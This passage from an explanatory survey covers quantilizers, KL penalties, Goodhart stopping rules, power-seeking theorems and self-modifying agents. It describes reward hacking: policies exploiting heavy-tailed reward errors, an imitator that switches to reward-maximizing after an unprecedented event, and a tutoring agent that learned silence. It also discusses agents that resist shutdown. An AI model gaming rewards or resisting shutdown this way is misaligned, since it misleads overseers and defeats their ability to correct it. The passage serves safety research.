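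*Quantilizers and Generative Models* points out that a natural way to build a quantilizer is to sample from a suitably conditioned generative model. An even simpler approximation is to draw n responses from a language model and keep the one with the highest score. No response becomes more than n times as likely as it is in a single draw, because it has to appear among the n draws to be kept.

### Staying close to a base policy

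Developers fine-tune language models with a KL penalty, which also limits selection, but more loosely than a quantilizer's cap because KL divergence is an average. If the base takes a harmful action once in a million times, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 takes it at most once in 100,000. The quantilizer's KL divergence from the base is at most log 10, or about 2.3, but another policy with a KL divergence of 2.3 could take the action about 20% of the time.

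The harm from this looseness depends partly on the errors in the reward. Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso showed in 2024 that a KL penalty can fail completely if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a large error falls more slowly than exponentially with its size. Suppose a response's reward is its true value plus an independent error, and the error exceeds any large x with probability 1/x². A policy could follow the base policy 99.9% of the time and otherwise sample from the one in a trillion of the base policy's responses whose error exceeds a million. Its KL divergence from the base policy is at most 0.001 × log(10¹²), or 0.028, yet its expected reward is more than 1,000 higher, with no change in expected true value.

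Choosing still more extreme responses, even less often, raises the reward without limit while the KL divergence approaches zero, so no fixed weight on the KL penalty prevents this. The policy's actual performance doesn't change in this example, but the policy would be dangerous if the responses with the largest reward errors were also harmful.

The outlook is better when errors are light-tailed. If the true value and the error are independent and both normally distributed, the best penalized policy raises the average true value by its variance divided by the penalty weight β, so lowering β keeps increasing the average true value. Kwa and his coauthors tested reward models for language and found results consistent with light tails, though they warned that future rewards might come from heavier-tailed sources.

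However, independence is a generous assumption. In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton trained language models on a learned reward and tracked a second reward that stood in for the true one. As the policies moved away from their starting point, the second reward rose and then fell. The fall was smaller with larger reward models and more training data.

### When the base policy is an imitator

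A KL limit also protects people only as well as the base policy does. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) consider a base policy that has learned to predict what trusted people do. The predictor may give a small probability to an action those people would never take, because it can't rule the action out. A policy identical to the predictor then has zero KL divergence from it but infinite KL divergence from the people's policy.

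Cohen and colleagues argue that an ideal Bayesian predictor has a systematic weakness in new situations, whereas random mistakes might cause only a minor problem. The predictor considers every program that could produce the people's behavior and gives shorter programs more weight.

1. Take any program that fits the data, and add an instruction to maximize reward once some event E happens.
2. If E has never happened, both programs have made the same predictions so far, so no amount of data can favor the original over the altered one.
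3. If the extra instruction takes 20 bits, the altered program has at least 2⁻²⁰, or about a millionth, of the original's weight.
4. When E finally happens, an agent can therefore switch to maximizing reward at a total KL cost of at most 20 bits, or about 14 in the natural-logarithm units used here.

A realistic instruction would take many more than 20 bits, but those bits count against the agent only once, however long it goes on maximizing. More training data helps only by making unprecedented events more complicated to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. Their result concerns an idealized predictor that no computer can run, so it shows a weakness in the principle but doesn't measure the risk in any particular model.

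They also looked for a similar weakness in practice by training an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The language model Mixtral was both the base policy and the student. The agent's reward was how positive the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and an empty reply scored 0.5. Each conversation had a total KL budget of 10 or 20.

With a budget of 20, the agent learned to say nothing. It used much of the budget early to establish a pattern of mutual silence, and staying silent after that used little more. With a budget of 10, it used almost all of the budget on the same strategy and had moderate success. A budget of 10 lets a policy confine itself to behavior that the base shows in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly answer a remark like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence.

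GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts and judged which teacher was better.

| Comparison | Less optimized teacher judged better |
|---|---|
| Base model against budget 10 | 84.7% |
| Base model against budget 20 | 88.7% |
| Budget 10 against budget 20 | 82.3% |

The last row supports the original hope, since the agent with the tighter limit behaved better. But even with the tighter limit, the teacher behaved clearly worse than it did without training. Making conversations longer with the same total budget didn't make silence less common, and with a budget of 20 it made silence more common. An agent can therefore change its strategy completely even when the KL divergence per word is small.

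Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of several plausible models of the people gives it. These probabilities sum to less than 1, and the imitator asks for help with the remaining probability. If one of the models is correct, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the people would. A KL limit relative to the imitator is therefore at least as strict as one relative to the people. Nobody yet knows a practical way to build this imitator.

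The quantilizer's bound also depends on the base distribution, but it weakens more gradually as the base gets less accurate. If the base is an imitator that wrongly gives a forbidden action a small probability, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 raises that probability at most tenfold.

### When to stop optimizing a proxy

A designer with no trusted base policy may still know roughly how wrong the surrogate is. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses this knowledge to decide when to stop optimizing. Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being good when people make it a target.

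We can describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Expected reward is a linear function of these frequencies, so each reward function has a fixed direction of steepest increase. The possible frequencies form a solid with flat faces. An optimizer that climbs a surrogate reward as steeply as possible first moves straight in the surrogate's direction, then turns to slide along each face it hits. If the true reward increases in a slightly different direction, the optimizer may start to lower it after enough turns.

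Suppose the true reward's direction is within an angle θ of the surrogate's. A step lowers the true reward if it points more than 90° away from the true reward's direction. So if a step points more than 90° − θ away from the surrogate's direction, it lowers at least one reward that could be the true one. Such a step raises the surrogate at less than sin θ times its maximum rate per unit of distance. The rule is to stop before the first such step.

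For example, if θ is 30°, the optimizer should stop when the surrogate's rate of increase drops below half of its maximum. If the rates on three successive stretches are 100%, 80% and 40% of the maximum, it stops before the third, whose direction is about 66° from the surrogate's. If the true reward's direction is 30° to one side of the surrogate's, it is 96° from the third stretch, and stopping avoids a slow fall in the true reward. If it is 30° to the other side, it is only 36° from the third stretch, and stopping prevents the true reward from rising at 80% of its maximum rate.

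The stopping point's surrogate score does not make it safe. If the first two stretches each have a length of 1, the surrogate has risen by 1.8, and the true reward must have risen by at least 1.26. Another policy with the same surrogate score might lie much further to the side, and at a sideways distance of 4, the true reward could have fallen by 0.44.

Karwowski and colleagues tested 30,400 combinations of small simulated environments, true rewards and surrogates. In 19.3% of them, the true reward rose and then fell as optimization increased. The stopping rule prevented every such fall but lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. In most of the tests, there was no fall to prevent, so optimizing less only reduced the reward.

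In a comment on a forum post about *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, John Wentworth objected that the famous failures don't involve surrogates that are slightly wrong everywhere. When British officials paid for dead snakes, people began to farm snakes, and the reward then had nothing to do with what the officials wanted. A co-author replied that two such rewards only seem close because people compare them on ordinary behavior. By the paper's measure, which covers all states and actions, the angle between them would be large. This answers the mathematical objection but leaves the designer with the difficulty of estimating θ, and if the estimate is too small, the rule may give no protection at all.

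Another commenter worried that the rule would stop too early to be useful. A video-game character that gets points for moving right might have to stop before the first pit, in case the true goal is to fall into it. Someone pointed out in reply that a small enough θ rules out such a perverse goal. The worry seems justified if the designer can't rule that goal out.

### Do agents that don't maximize still keep their options open?

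For many goals, an agent does better if it stays switched on and keeps its options open, so this worry about powerful agents doesn't depend on a particular mistake in the surrogate. Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli proved that many decision rules other than perfect maximization also tend to produce this behavior, so optimizing only approximately may not prevent it.

Suppose an agent can go left to one outcome or right to a choice of two, and the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. A maximizer goes right in four of the six possible orders. An agent that minimizes utility also goes right in four. A satisficer that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 always goes right in two of the orders and is equally likely to go either way in the other four, so it never favors left.

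The general condition is that the rule is "retargetable," meaning that whenever it favors left, swapping the utilities of some outcomes makes it favor right. If n different swaps do this, and no two of them ever turn left-favoring orders of the utilities into the same right-favoring order, then the rule favors right under at least n times as many orders as it favors left. If right offers 500 copies of the option on the left, for example, the ratio is at least 500 to 1. The condition covers rules that depend only on the expected utilities of the available outcomes, including maximizing, satisficing and choosing the best of k random options.

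The theorem also covers quantilizers, but only those whose base distribution treats all outcomes alike. If the base goes right 1% of the time, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 goes right at most 2% of the time, whatever the utilities are. The theorem therefore leaves intact the protection from a carefully chosen base, but it undermines the idea that weaker optimization alone is enough for safety.

The argument is weakest where it moves from counting goals to predicting what an actual agent will do. Designers and training processes don't pick goals by shuffling utilities at random, and the few goals they produce could all favor left. Turner has made a similar criticism of Karwowski and colleagues' geometric picture, calling the uniformly random selection of reward functions "an extremely dubious assumption" in the comments on their post. Keeping options open also isn't always harmful. The theorem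 gives a reason to check whether even a poor optimizer resists being switched off, but it doesn't give the probability of that resistance.

### Small losses now, large losses later

Approximate optimization can also make an agent less stable. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) studies agents that can replace their own policies. An agent earns a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ < 1. Its total discounted reward, as valued at the start, is within ε of the best possible.

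If the agent's policy loses L from step t onward, that loss is discounted to γ^(t−1) · L at the start. The guarantee requires the discounted loss to be at most ε, so L can be as large as ε/γ^(t−1), up to the maximum possible loss of 1/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, the most an agent can earn from any point onward is 100. If ε is 0.1, the agent starts within 0.1% of the best. The permitted loss grows to 1 by step 230, to 10 by step 459 and to 100 by step 689. The agent could adopt a policy that performs perfectly for nearly 700 steps and earns nothing afterwards. An agent that kept its original policy would never lose this much if that policy was within 0.1 of the best in every situation.

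The loss can grow exponentially over time because the agent's objective gives later steps almost no weight, not because errors compound. If γ is 1 and the agent runs for a fixed time, the same formula allows a loss of only ε at every step. The result matters for people who care about later steps more than the agent does, perhaps because they introduced discounting only to make planning easier.

Slightly mistaken knowledge doesn't make a perfect optimizer much worse over time, even if it can modify itself. Suppose its estimate of the reward is off by at most 0.0005 at each step and it starts within 0.1 of the best possible total. Tětek and colleagues prove that it then stays within 0.1 at every later step. It always acts optimally by its own nearly correct estimate, so it has no reason to adopt a policy that would do worse by that estimate.

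In this model, a perfect optimizer with a slightly wrong objective can be safer than an approximate optimizer with the right one. The comparison assumes that the slightly wrong objective is close to the right one in every situation, which is rarely true of learned rewards. It also describes the worst case, in which the agent can change itself without limit and nobody can correct it. If people can notice the decline and restore an earlier policy, the loss need not be this large.
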